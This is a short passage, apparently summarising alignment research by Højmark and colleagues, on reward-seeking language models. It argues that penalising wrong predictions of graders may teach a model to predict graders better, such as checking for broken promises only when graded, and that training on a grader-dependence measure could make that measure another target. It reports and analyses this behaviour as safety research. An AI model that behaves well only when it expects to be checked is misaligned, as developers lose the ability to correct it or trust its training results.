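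When training penalises a reward-seeker for predicting its grader wrongly, the model may learn to predict graders better and still seek reward. For example, if developers punish it for breaking a promise to a supervisor, it may learn only that graders of such tasks check for broken promises. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from earlier work, in which alignment training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

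A more capable model should make fewer of these mistakes, which leaves training fewer chances to correct it. Developers could instead measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about graders, and discard the versions whose behaviour depends on them most. But if they trained the model to do well on that measurement, the measurement would become another score for the model to predict.
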